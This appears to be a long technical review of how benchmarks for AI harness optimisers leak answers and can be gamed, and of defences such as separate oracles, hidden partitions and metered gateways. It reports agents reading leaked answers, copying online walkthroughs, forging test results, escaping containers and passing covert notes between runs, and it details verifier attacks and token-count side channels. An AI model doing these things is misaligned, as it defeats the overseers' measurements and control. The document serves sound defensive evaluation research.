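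Lu and colleagues attribute the leak to overly detailed error messages. Their illustration of the attack shows that the service also gave the submitted program a record containing the answer, although the published interface specifies only a problem number and a problem statement. Removing the error text would have blocked the route that GPT-5.3-Codex used. But a program with access to the answers can also pass information to the optimiser by choosing which problems to get right, because the service reports which ones it solved. A disclosure policy therefore has to limit what candidate code receives as well as what the server sends back.

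The layout contributed to the leak, though it was not the immediate cause. A system that ran submissions in a third container could also have sent the answers along with the questions by mistake, but it would have needed an explicit transfer step, where the operator could check that only the questions were included. In the shared container, even when the record is clean, the answers are in the same container as untrusted code, protected only by that container's internal restrictions.

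The optimiser obtained only development answers, and the attack did not carry over to the test set, which Lu and colleagues take as support for their held-out evaluation. They also report that none of the five trials their auditor flagged among the main results had an inflated test score. This is reassuring about what happened but weak evidence about what the layout can withstand. A table of stolen development answers was of no use on the science test because the development questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and the test questions came from GPQA Diamond.

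A more direct attack would not have needed the development answers. If the test records also contained their answers, a submitted program could have returned them during the final run. Running the test last does not prevent this, because the attack needs no error message and no further step by the optimiser. To prevent it, the candidate has to run in a place that holds no answers, and its output has to be scored somewhere else.

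### Published questions, remembered answers and solutions online

An evaluation server can restrict access only to its own copy of the test cases. HarnessOpt-Bench and the Meta-Agent Challenge both take all their cases from public benchmarks. Ursekar and colleagues released partition lists, which other researchers need to repeat the evaluation. A later optimiser, or the developer of a later model, can use the same lists to identify exactly which public questions make up the test.

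VeRO was more directly exposed to the same risk, since several of its optimisers could search and read the web. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could find answers in public copies of a benchmark and write them into the target agent, and that VeRO does not guard against this.

Either of the two models in a run may also have memorised test answers in training, and no restriction on the sandbox can remove them. If the optimiser's model has memorised answers, it can write them into the harness. If the target agent's model has, the seed may score well from the start, which leaves less room for improvement, or a new prompt may bring out answers that the seed's prompt did not. The gain from such a prompt would look like better harness design, although part of it came from memorised answers.

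VeRO's version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows one way to reduce the problem. To select for questions that require an agent to look something up, Ursekar and colleagues started with about 800 and kept the 171 that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed when asked directly. A newer model may know more of the answers, so the operator would have to repeat the filtering for each new model.

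Agents can also find solutions while they work. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past agent evaluations for cheating. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent gets a solution during the evaluation, from training data contamination. Solution contamination can affect even a model completed before the benchmark existed.

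One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a collection of exercises from past hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string. Competitors had published walkthroughs of many of the exercises. In the logs for 40 exercises, CAISI found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving an exercise by looking up a solution online, and one of the older o3 doing so. In one instance, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string, and submitted what it found.

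CAISI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old bugs in open-source software. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages. In two instances across 498 tasks, o3 instead used it to read a newer version of the software, in which someone had already fixed the bug. CAISI did not find any other model in that comparison doing this successfully.

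Some of the material was already in the working environment. CAISI found that agents had come across a Cybench solution in a configuration file included by accident. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a repository's history, but not at the fix for the bug it was working on. Cutting off the network would not have prevented either case, so an operator also has to search the sandbox for leftover solutions and remove any project history that postdates the task.

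These counts are small, and CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. People checked every reported success, but the search tool may have missed others, and the number of attempts on each exercise varied between models. The findings are also dated, and the only two models that found Cybench solutions online were among the newer and more capable ones in the logs, so the low totals are weak evidence of how often the optimisers benchmarked in 2026 would cheat.

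### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies address different parts of the problem, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Answers remembered from training | Solutions found online during a run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cases | Prevents the problem while the cases stay secret | Prevents the problem while the cases stay secret | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions or repeat the test |
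| Fresh cases | Works for models trained before the cases appeared | Works until somebody publishes solutions | The operator must keep replacing them |
| Network allow-list | No effect | Works if no permitted site carries solutions | Unsuitable for tasks that need the open web |
| Cached web snapshot | No effect | Works if the operator has removed solutions from it | Somebody has to collect and clean the pages |

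Private cases offer the widest protection, but unless the operator runs the target agent's language model itself, the company that serves the model receives every test question the agent answers. Private cases also don't fix a weak verifier. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on known software vulnerabilities, that includes some private tasks. Several models still satisfied the scoring system on some of this version's tasks without exploiting the intended vulnerability.

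Using recent problems protects a test only for a limited time. For its mathematics task, the Meta-Agent Challenge uses competition problems from 2022 and 2023 for development and problems from 2024 and 2025 for the test. The test problems had still been public for about a year or more when the newest of the 2026 models took part. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that future versions of HarnessOpt-Bench vary the cases, tool behaviour and verifier from run to run. They propose this mainly to expose strategies that depend on fixed details of the evaluation, but changing the facts in a question would also make a stored answer wrong.

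An allow-list, which blocks every connection except those to named addresses, fails if an agent can get the answers from a permitted site. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes obtained the newer code through the ordinary package installer, which an operator would naturally permit. Limiting the installer to package versions from before the bug fix would have prevented this. A search engine is harder to restrict. Lu and colleagues allow 2,500 web searches in each phase of their science task, and the test uses public GPQA questions, so a submitted agent could search for a question's wording and might find its answer.

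For research tasks, a cached snapshot is usually the better choice. The agent searches a stored collection of pages instead of the live web, as in BrowseComp-Plus. Ursekar and colleagues also recommend snapshots because live search results change, so the same agent may succeed one day and fail the next. With a snapshot, every optimiser's target agent works from the same pages. The operator can also search the collection for copies of the test questions before the first run, which is impossible with the live web.

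The firm with the archive of contracts has a hidden test that is easier to protect than those of most public benchmarks. Its questions and documents have never been online, and its target agent needs only the archive and a language model. The firm can block all other connections without making the task harder, provided it either lets the model's provider see the questions or runs the model on its own machines.

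## Running a candidate's code without trusting what it reports

The firm's verifier only has to compare a short answer with a stored one, but a programming benchmark usually has to run the agent's code, because reading a program is an unreliable way to tell whether it works. Once running, that code may be able to falsify the measurement by changing the tests or writing a false result to the log that the verifier takes the score from. Stopping the agent before the tests run doesn't prevent this, because the code it left behind can still do anything the test environment permits.

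A task in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs in existing software projects, illustrates the problem. The agent has to extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which takes every second character, yields "ace". The interpreter is written in Go, and so is DeepSWE's test, a function that contains the expression, the expected value and the comparison. The test program runs the modified interpreter in its own process, so the agent's code can reach all three.

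*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework that keeps the expected value and the comparison outside the environment where the tests run. It assumes that the agent's code takes complete control of that environment. It also assumes that the agent may know all of the grading code and lacks only the hidden test data and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run.

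### From changed files to a verdict

SplitBench grades the ABS task as follows.

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment, where it can try out expressions. These trials do not affect the score.
2. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench compares its files with the originals. It looks only within a declared scope, which here is the interpreter's repository without the test files and the build cache. The changed files are the candidate.
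3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the task's original image. It builds the modified interpreter once, before any test input arrives, and saves a snapshot of the result.
4. For each case, SplitBench starts a fresh environment from the snapshot, with no network access. A case is a test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The environment receives a challenge, which is a list of expressions without their expected values.
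5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns what came out, such as the string "ace" or an error message. It makes no judgement about whether the output is correct.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the declared fields and stays within the size limits.
7. The oracle, a separate program on the operator's side that holds the expected values, compares them with the returned ones and decides whether the case passes.

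The full conversion of this task covers 12 tests with 109 inputs, in four cases, and the candidate has to pass all of them.

The scope in step 2 stops an agent from planting tools for the tests to use. In a known attack on Terminal-Bench, the agent replaces a download utility that the test setup then calls. Under SplitBench, the altered utility lies outside the scope and never reaches the test environment. The fresh environments in step 4 stop one case from affecting another. While converting Terminal-Bench, Houlamy and colleagues found a task in which one part of the test could alter the program that the next part would run.

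Even if the candidate takes over the adapter and can return anything, a false claim that every test passed has no effect, because the oracle compares values. To pass, the candidate must return "ace" for an expression it receives only when the test runs, and the correct values for the other inputs. If the tests are thorough, the easiest way to do that is to implement the feature.

The candidate could also attack the oracle through the data it sends. During the project, a reviewing agent found that one oracle allocated memory based on a number the candidate reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Houlamy and colleagues then limited each oracle's memory. If the candidate's data makes the oracle crash or hang, the case fails and the host keeps running.

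Some tasks don't require the verifier to run anything. In a Terminal-Bench task about chess, the agent writes the winning moves to a file, and SplitBench reads the file up to a size limit and compares the moves. The firm would score its agent's answers the same way.

### Where other frameworks compute the verdict

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that its evaluation framework, Inspect AI, runs outside the agent's sandbox and sends commands into it. Inspect's scoring programs also stay outside. However, UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes how a scorer can inspect the sandbox's contents, and UK AISI's *Sandboxing* lists scorers that execute arbitrary code among the reasons to use a sandbox. According to Houlamy and colleagues, a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. The scorer is then trustworthy, but it takes its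 measurements in an environment where the agent may have altered files and tools.

UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* gives an example from an Inspect version of PaperBench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers. The scorer ran the agent's reproduction script in the agent's own sandbox, so the result could depend on packages the agent had installed or files it had left outside its submission. UK AISI designed a clean sandbox for this step. The document addresses accidental dependence rather than cheating, but a clean sandbox also excludes files the agent deliberately planted outside its submission.

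The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, applies the agent's patch in a fresh container and reads the results from the test log. Code in the patch can write to that log, as a comment in the harness's source code notes. The harness catches a forged pass only if the test command also ends with an error.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE both use a task framework called Harbor. In its shared mode, which Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses, Harbor copies the tests into the agent's container, runs them there and writes the score to a file in the same container. In May 2026, Harbor (2026) introduced a separate mode, in which the task's author lists the files to copy into a second sandbox for verification. The tests then don't depend on the rest of the agent's container, but they can't examine a process the agent left running there. DeepSWE uses the separate mode, but it applies the agent's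 patch and runs the tests in the second sandbox, so the submitted code and the score are still in the same place.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker, the closest of these designs to SplitBench. It runs submitted code inside the verifier's container as a user with few privileges, so that the code can no longer report its own result. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions and the operating system's kernel. Each task's author also decides whether to use the Worker and which of the program's signals to trust.

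| Framework | Where submitted code runs | Where the verdict arises | What submitted code may still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Typically the agent's sandbox | Inspect's own process, outside the sandbox | Files and tools that the scorer relies on |
| SWE-bench harness | Fresh container | The test log from that container | The log |
| Harbor, shared verifier | Agent's container | The same container | Tests, tools and the score file |
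| Harbor, separate verifier | Verifier's container, if the tests run the code | The same container | Tests and results, once the code is running |
| Rewardkit Worker | Verifier's container, as an unprivileged user | The same container, under another user | Later cases, and the answers if permissions or the kernel fail |
| SplitBench | Fresh environment for each case | Oracle outside that environment | The values it returns |

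### How far a separate container helps

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection a separate verifier gives. Their system first moves a task's verifier into its own container and copies over only the agent's output files. It then improves the verifier in rounds. In each round, a language model that can read the verifier's code looks for a way to pass without doing the task, and the same model, in a separate role, repairs the weakness. The system accepts a repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds.

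A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then had stronger models attack the results. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful, and the table gives the percentage of its attempts that passed by cheating.

| What the attacker knew | Original verifier | Separate verifier | Separate verifier after up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
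| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone defeated most of the documented exploits, but it made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the verifier. After the repairs, that attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts. The corresponding figures were 81.1% on KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics processors, and 74.2% on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The repairs had little effect on honest work. Opus 5 passed 93.1% of its honest attempts on the original Terminal-Bench tasks and 91.2% on the repaired ones.

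The repairs did not replace separation. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same process without it, documented exploits still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts.

Houlamy and colleagues attribute the remaining success to the verdict still being computed where the agent's code runs. In a task from Zeng and colleagues' paper, for example, the agent has to correct a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. Moving the verifier had little effect at first because the system copied the agent's whole working directory, including altered tests. Once the system copied only one file, GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as the attacker, found a new route after each repair. It interfered with the functions that compared results, then with their replacements, and later tried skipping tests and ending them early. The final version withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts, so repeated repair can work, but the repairs have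 to cover every way the code might disturb a test running beside it.

The figure is probably also high because test scripts often contain the expected values. An attacker that reads the script can sometimes write out the answers without touching the verifier. Separating the containers doesn't prevent this if the attacker already has the code.

An earlier version of the same approach did less well. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that this version reduced the success rate of documented exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The difference may be partly because KernelBench tasks all have the same form, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests and weaknesses.

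### Converting existing benchmarks

SplitBench would be of limited use if it required new benchmarks, so Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, keeping the tests and changing only how the grading works. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent wrote each conversion, and another checked it for faults until it approved the result. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices.

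SplitBench converted 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89, for a total of 180. Of the 22 failures, 14 occurred because SplitBench grades files and the values programs return, so it cannot handle a task whose result is a running service or one that sets a target for speed. The rest had other causes, such as a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, and at least one security problem in 67. An operator who asks an agent to convert a benchmark should therefore not use the agent's first version.

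To check that the conversions graded honest work as before, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded the resulting files with both SplitBench and the benchmark's original grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 5 of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

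The comparison leaves out seven GPT attempts that SplitBench did not grade because two conversions wrongly rejected a type of file link. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%.

In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the oracle accepts the original test program's report on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. DeepSWE uses large numbers of these tests, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. A candidate could forge the report to hide that it had broken an existing feature. Forging it would not be enough to pass, because the oracle still compares values for the new feature.

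### Attacks on the converted tasks

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The native graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The zero partly follows from the selection rule, because Houlamy and colleagues required any conversion that accepted an attack written for it to be corrected or left out of the set. The 230 is more informative, since nobody adjusted the native graders in response to the attacks.

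A later campaign is a better test of SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass on each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it. The model made one attempt per task with a general description of SplitBench and another with the task's adapter and the oracle's code, but it never had the hidden data. Its own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

| Outcome | General description only | Grading code as well |
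|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attempts exploited tests that were already too loose, such as those that try only a few fixed inputs or check that a result exists without checking how the program produced it. These weaknesses affected 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks, but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. HarnessOpt-Bench also includes Terminal-Bench, so these weaknesses matter for optimisers too. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have released four versions since 2.0, the latest with a hardened grader.

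The oracle checks only the values a candidate returns, so it cannot determine how the candidate produced them. The three faked implementations show this limit. One passed the requested calculations to another library that could already do them. The other two interfered with the adapter and produced results that an informed reader could infer from the task and the oracle's code.

One of the two conversion errors was a comment in an oracle's code that revealed the answer. The reviewing agent missed it, although Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed it.

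The campaign did not test whether an attacker could escape SplitBench's container or compromise the relay or the proxy, which control network traffic. The instructions excluded these attacks because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the attacker. SplitBench runs on Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents exploited a known flaw in the Linux kernel to act outside a container. A similar escape would defeat every boundary described here.

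SplitBench's attacker could read the grading code and passed in 25% of completed attempts, compared with 63% for the attacker in Zeng and colleagues' test of repaired verifiers. The tasks and models differed, so the gap does not measure the advantage of one design over the other. The attackers also had different information. Zeng and colleagues' attacker could read any answers the verifier's code contained, whereas SplitBench stores the expected values in data files separate from the oracle's code, so an operator can publish the code without the answers.

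### Giving the candidate a language model

SplitBench's sequence still applies when an optimiser submits a harness and the candidate is therefore itself an agent. For the firm, the candidate is the set of changed harness files, and the challenge is one question. A fresh sandbox holds the harness and the document archive, and the harness returns an answer of limited length. The server compares that answer with the answer key, which never enters the sandbox. The Meta-Agent Challenge does not keep the answers separate in this way, because it runs submitted programs alongside them.

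Tasks like those in Terminal-Bench need the sequence twice, because the target agent's work may also be code. The server runs the harness in one sandbox, captures the files the target agent produced, and tests them in another sandbox.

The sandbox that runs the harness cannot be completely closed, because the target agent needs a language model. SplitBench's test environments have no network, so a candidate that receives a challenge cannot pass it on. With a model connection, every question reaches at least the company that serves the model. The company's interface may also offer file storage, where one run could leave material for another. It may offer web search or code execution too, and these run on the company's own machines, which the operator's network rules do not cover.

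Agents have already used a permitted service in this way. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations could install software from a server called a package mirror. They used its shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs.

SplitBench already uses a relay for the agent that works on a task, and an operator could reuse it for candidates. The relay adds the password to each model request itself and by default forwards only requests for text generation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a comparable strict isolation level on its platform. It rejects requests that use the model provider's tools but still accepts images and files sent within a request. These restrictions prevent an optimiser from using some designs, such as a harness built around the provider's own web search, so a research benchmark has to supply its own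 search tool.

In a two-sandbox design, only the first sandbox needs the connection. The second, where the server tests the files, can run without network access, so the test inputs stay inside it.

A model connection also makes failures harder to interpret. SplitBench counts a crash or timeout in the test environment as a failed case, because the candidate controls that environment. Only an infrastructure fault makes an attempt invalid. But a sound candidate may time out because the model provider has an outage. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between verdicts on the model, scoring errors, and samples the scorer could not judge, and it excludes the unjudged samples from the average. UK AISI also lets a scorer distinguish a program that ran too long from a sandbox that stopped responding.

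Dropping cases from the score is risky when an optimiser has written the code. Suppose the firm's candidate answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, for a score of 0.55. If it could make 20 of its 45 failures look like outages, and the server dropped them, the score would rise to 55/80, or 0.69. The server should therefore treat a failure as an outage only if the gateway's own records show one, and then repeat the case instead of dropping it.

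Because every model request goes through the gateway, its records also give the operator an account of the candidate's work that the candidate cannot alter. If a harness gives correct answers about long documents without sending any of their text to the model, it may contain stored answers. Houlamy and colleagues suggest using reviews of these records to inform a person's decision rather than to change a verdict automatically, because an agent can write text intended to mislead an automated reviewer.

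### Returning scores to the optimiser

SplitBench runs its tests after the agent has stopped and reports the results only to the operator, so the agent cannot learn from them. An optimiser, however, needs test results to guide its search.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work in parallel on a problem, such as making a program run in fewer processor cycles. The system evaluates their candidates with protected code outside the agents' environments, then gives each agent the status and score of its last trial, along with any available information about correctness. Agents can therefore receive feedback without having access to the verifier. This feedback reveals more when a task has fixed hidden answers than when the score is a count of cycles.

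An attacker can also improve its chances by trying repeatedly and learning from feedback. SplitBench's attacker had one attempt at each level of knowledge and never saw a result, so its failure rate is not a good estimate for an optimiser that can submit a candidate, see the score and try again. Repeated attempts help even without feedback. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts on Zeng and colleagues' repaired verifiers, but it succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the tasks.

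A candidate may be able to send information out of the sandbox through anything it can influence and the optimiser can observe. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, answers leaked through error messages, but token counts could also carry information. The HarnessOpt-Bench server counts the target agent's tokens against the optimiser's budget. If the optimiser can see the exact amount left, a candidate could use more or fewer tokens depending on what a validation question contains. A total with a million possible values can carry up to about 20 bits, whereas an average over 100 right-or-wrong answers carries fewer than 7. Variation in the length of the model's replies would blur the signal, though a candidate that controls its own requests could compensate for some of that. The operator can limit the leak by reporting usage in coarse steps, but this gives the optimiser a less exact measure of each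 candidate's token use.

A weak verifier is a more serious problem once the optimiser gets feedback. A flaw in the verifier, such as accepting any answer that contains the right phrase, affects the test partition as well as the development partition, unlike a stolen development answer, which is useless if the test questions are different. An optimiser can discover the flaw from development results and write a prompt that exploits it, and the candidate's test score will rise even though the optimiser never saw a test case. Neither a hidden partition nor a separate oracle prevents this. The operator has to find such flaws before the first run, for example with the kind of attack and repair that Zeng and colleagues automated.

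The final test needs the model connection but not the feedback, because the search is over by then.

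## Metering and capping what a search may spend

An operator can also use the gateway that carries a candidate's model requests to limit what a search spends. Limits matter because a larger allowance can raise an optimiser's score without any change in its skill. In the VeRO paper, Ursekar and colleagues gave one optimiser 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 evaluations and ran it three times at each level. On TAU-Bench Retail, where the target agent handles customer-service requests for a shop, the held-out score rose from 0.412 with 2 evaluations to 0.528 with 32. That gain is about as large as the gap they found on the same task between two optimiser models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.2-Codex (0.40). If two research groups had tested those models with different allowances, readers could not have told whether the gap came from the models or the allowances.

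More evaluations did not always help. On GAIA the score rose from 0.119 with 2 evaluations to 0.195 with 8, then fell to 0.170 with 32, and on the mathematics and science tasks it barely changed. Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *AGL-SKILL*, also found a weak effect when they gave coding agents $5, $10 or $25 to improve a target agent on each of five benchmarks. The $25 runs beat the $5 runs in two thirds of the comparisons, by only 0.03 on average, and a quarter of the optimisers with $25 stopped with more than a fifth of it unspent. An operator cannot know in advance whether more spending will help on a new benchmark, so it is safest to give every optimiser the same allowance and enforce it.

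### What to count

Evaluation requests are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor measure of resource use because one request may cover a single case or a whole partition. In VeRO's main study, each request covered a full partition, so a budget of 8 requests meant roughly 400 to 800 runs of the target agent.

Counting case runs removes that ambiguity. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of improving tool-using agents, and gave each the same number of case runs but only logged the money spent. However, a harness can do far more work on each case than the seed did. In one of VeRO's case studies, an optimiser added aggressive retries and several rounds of verification to an agent that answers factual questions. The agent's average time per question rose from 26.6 to 107.8 seconds, and its accuracy on one test set rose from 64.7% to 70.3%.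 This version still used no more evaluations or case runs than the original.

Token counts do reflect such differences, which can be large. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 twice on OfficeQA with the same coding harness and recorded 3.1 million target-agent tokens in one run and 16.9 million in the other. But token counts measure cost inconsistently, because providers charge more for output than for input and less for cached input, and models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

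Measuring all of this in money puts it on one scale but ties the benchmark to a price list. If a provider halves its prices, a $10 budget buys twice as much, and new results are no longer comparable with old ones.

A time limit is simple to enforce, but the amount of work it allows depends on the speed of the machines. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, where optimisers have 12 or 24 hours, Lu and colleagues addressed this on the three shorter tasks by giving each run its own copy of the target agent's model on its own graphics processor. On the other two tasks, the agents called commercial services, whose speed an operator cannot control. The time a run takes also may not track the number of case runs it uses. Two of VeRO's Terminal-Bench runs were each capped at 178 case runs. One used all 178 in just under 7 hours, while the other used 129 in more than 12 and a half hours.

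Some searches need their own budget unit. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning experiments. Each agent gets five trials, and each trial uses about 10% of the original experiment's training budget. Because a shortened experiment gives a different result from a full one, the benchmark also measures the starting configuration at the reduced budget. Similarly, a harness benchmark that limits time or tokens per case must run the seed under the same limits as the candidates.

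| System | What the cap counts | Allowance per run |
|---|---|---|
| VeRO, main study | Evaluations, each a full pass over a partition | 8 |
| VeRO, Terminal-Bench study | Case runs | 89 or 178 |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | Evaluation requests, case runs and target-agent tokens | 100 or 200 requests and four full passes per partition, plus a token cap |
| AGL-SKILL | Money spent by the optimiser and target agent together | $5, $10 or $25 |
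| Meta-Agent Challenge | Time, with quotas on model and search use | 12 or 24 hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | Case runs, each with its own time, turn and token limits | The same number for every method |
| AgentHPOBench | Shortened training runs | 5 |

### From one counter to several limits

VeRO enforces its budget through a gated runner, which runs each evaluation, deducts it from the budget and blocks any request that would exceed it. Because the runner keeps the count, the optimiser cannot miscount its evaluations as it did in the unrestricted run.

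Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that this budget is incomplete. Two optimisers can make the same number of evaluations and differ greatly in the tokens, tool calls and money they use along the way. They suggest limiting several quantities at once, and HarnessOpt-Bench does so. Each evaluation request j has a cost vector c_j, a list with one entry for each quantity, and the budget B is a list of caps. The search must satisfy

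Σ_j c_j ≤ B

separately for every entry in the list.

Suppose the firm with the archive of contracts keeps its allowance of 400 case runs per partition and adds a cap of 10 million target-agent tokens. The seed uses 12,000 tokens per question, so evaluating it on 30 development questions uses 30 development runs, no validation runs and 360,000 tokens. At that rate, all 800 case runs would use 9.6 million tokens, which is under the cap. A candidate that reads every document in full might use 40,000 tokens per question, and at that rate the cap would end the search after 250 case runs. The optimiser has to decide whether testing a design that uses more tokens is worth having fewer measurements.

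In the published HarnessOpt-Bench runs, the case allowance was the binding limit. The median optimiser used 82% of it, and more than half of the runs exhausted it on at least one partition. On OfficeQA, four passes over both partitions come to 588 case runs. An optimiser that used 82% of them over 8 requests, the median number, would run about 60 cases per request. Ursekar and colleagues do not give a figure for the token cap.

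The paper gives two figures for the cap on requests, 100 and 200 per partition. Only 200 fits its statement that the median of 8 requests is 4% of the cap. Each of the two partitions may allow 100 requests, with the results section wrongly giving the total as the figure per partition, but the paper does not confirm this. Whichever figure is right, an operator could lower the cap to 20 with little effect on a typical search, and that would make it impractical to extract validation results one case at a time.

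### The optimiser's own model use

HarnessOpt-Bench does not cap the optimiser's use of its own language model, so the benchmark's results estimate what an optimiser can achieve when its reasoning is not the scarce resource. AGL-SKILL charges both the optimiser's and the target agent's calls to the same dollar budget, and discloses this to the optimiser in its prompt.

How much this choice matters depends on which of the two models is expensive to run. In AGL-SKILL, Tsui and colleagues paired frontier optimisers with a small target model, GPT-5.4 mini, and spent about two thirds of the money on the optimiser's calls. In VeRO's Terminal-Bench study, each full evaluation cost about $180, while the optimiser cost $2.41 to $3.13 for the whole run, or about 1% of the total, so capping its model use would have saved almost nothing.

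A shared dollar budget gives an optimiser with an expensive model fewer evaluations. That suits a firm deciding which optimiser to pay for, since the firm will face the same trade-off. It suits a researcher less, because a difference in results between two models may come from their prices. Separate limits give every optimiser the same evidence but don't penalise one that reasons at ten times the length. Even an operator who leaves reasoning uncapped should publish the amount used beside the score, so that readers can see how much a gain required.

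### What happens to each model call

A gateway can enforce limits only if the sandbox has no other route to the model, which is one reason to keep the providers' credentials out of the sandbox. AGL-SKILL allows the sandbox to connect only to the gateway and supplies credentials for the gateway itself.

1. When the server starts a sandbox, it issues a temporary pass that works only at the gateway and identifies the run, the case and the account to charge.
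2. The program in the sandbox sends its request to the gateway with this pass.
3. The gateway compares the requested model with the list of models allowed for that account and rejects any other.
4. It checks that the account has enough left to pay for the call.
5. It adds the provider's real password and forwards the request.
6. When the reply arrives, it charges the account for the tokens used and writes the call to a log.

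The gateway should check the model named in each request because, as Lu and colleagues point out, an agent could otherwise change the name and get a stronger model from the same provider. HarnessOpt-Bench logs input, cached and output tokens separately for each attempt at a case, so an auditor can recompute every total.

HarnessOpt-Bench has a separate budget for each scope, a group of calls that the gateway accounts for together. The optimiser's calls and the target agent's calls need different scopes because they need different models. On OfficeQA, the target agent may use only DeepSeek V4 Flash. If both scopes shared one list of allowed models, a candidate could send its questions to the optimiser's stronger model.

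The optimiser must also be unable to call the target agent's model on its own uncapped account. Its sandbox contains the target agent's code and the development questions, so with access to that model it could run the whole development partition as often as it liked, bypassing the case allowance. Keeping the model off the optimiser's list of permitted models prevents these exact rehearsals. The optimiser may still be able to run the harness with its own model as a stand-in, which could reveal broken tools and program errors without using the case allowance. Only a cap on the optimiser's use of its own model would limit that.

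The final test also needs its own budget. Otherwise, an optimiser that used up the whole budget during the search would leave nothing for the evaluation that determines its score.

### Parallel cases and the last of the budget

Enforcing a token cap is harder when several questions run at once. Suppose the firm's optimiser has used 9.5 million of its 10 million tokens and requests an evaluation of 20 questions, which the server runs in parallel. Each question may use up to 60,000 tokens. If the server checks only whether the total so far is below the cap, it admits all 20, which could use another 1.2 million tokens and bring the total to 10.7 million before the next check.

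The remedy is to reserve the maximum number of tokens each question may use before admitting it. With 500,000 tokens left and a limit of 60,000 per question, the server can admit 8 questions, reserving 480,000 tokens. When a question finishes, the server deducts the tokens it used from the budget and releases the rest of its reservation. If the first two questions use 25,000 tokens each, they release 70,000, which with the 20,000 unreserved tokens is enough to admit a ninth. The total cannot exceed 10 million as long as the gateway stops any question that reaches 60,000.

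Reserving tokens for each question slows the end of a search and may leave almost 60,000 tokens that no question can use. The gateway could instead reserve tokens for each model call, since it can count the input before forwarding the request and limit the length of the reply. Much less of the budget would be reserved at any moment, but the budget may run out partway through a question, wasting the tokens already used on it.

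If the remaining budget will not cover an evaluation, the server should refuse the request before starting and report how many questions it can still guarantee to run. If it instead ran 8 of the 20 requested questions and returned their average, the optimiser might compare that figure with another candidate's score on all 20.

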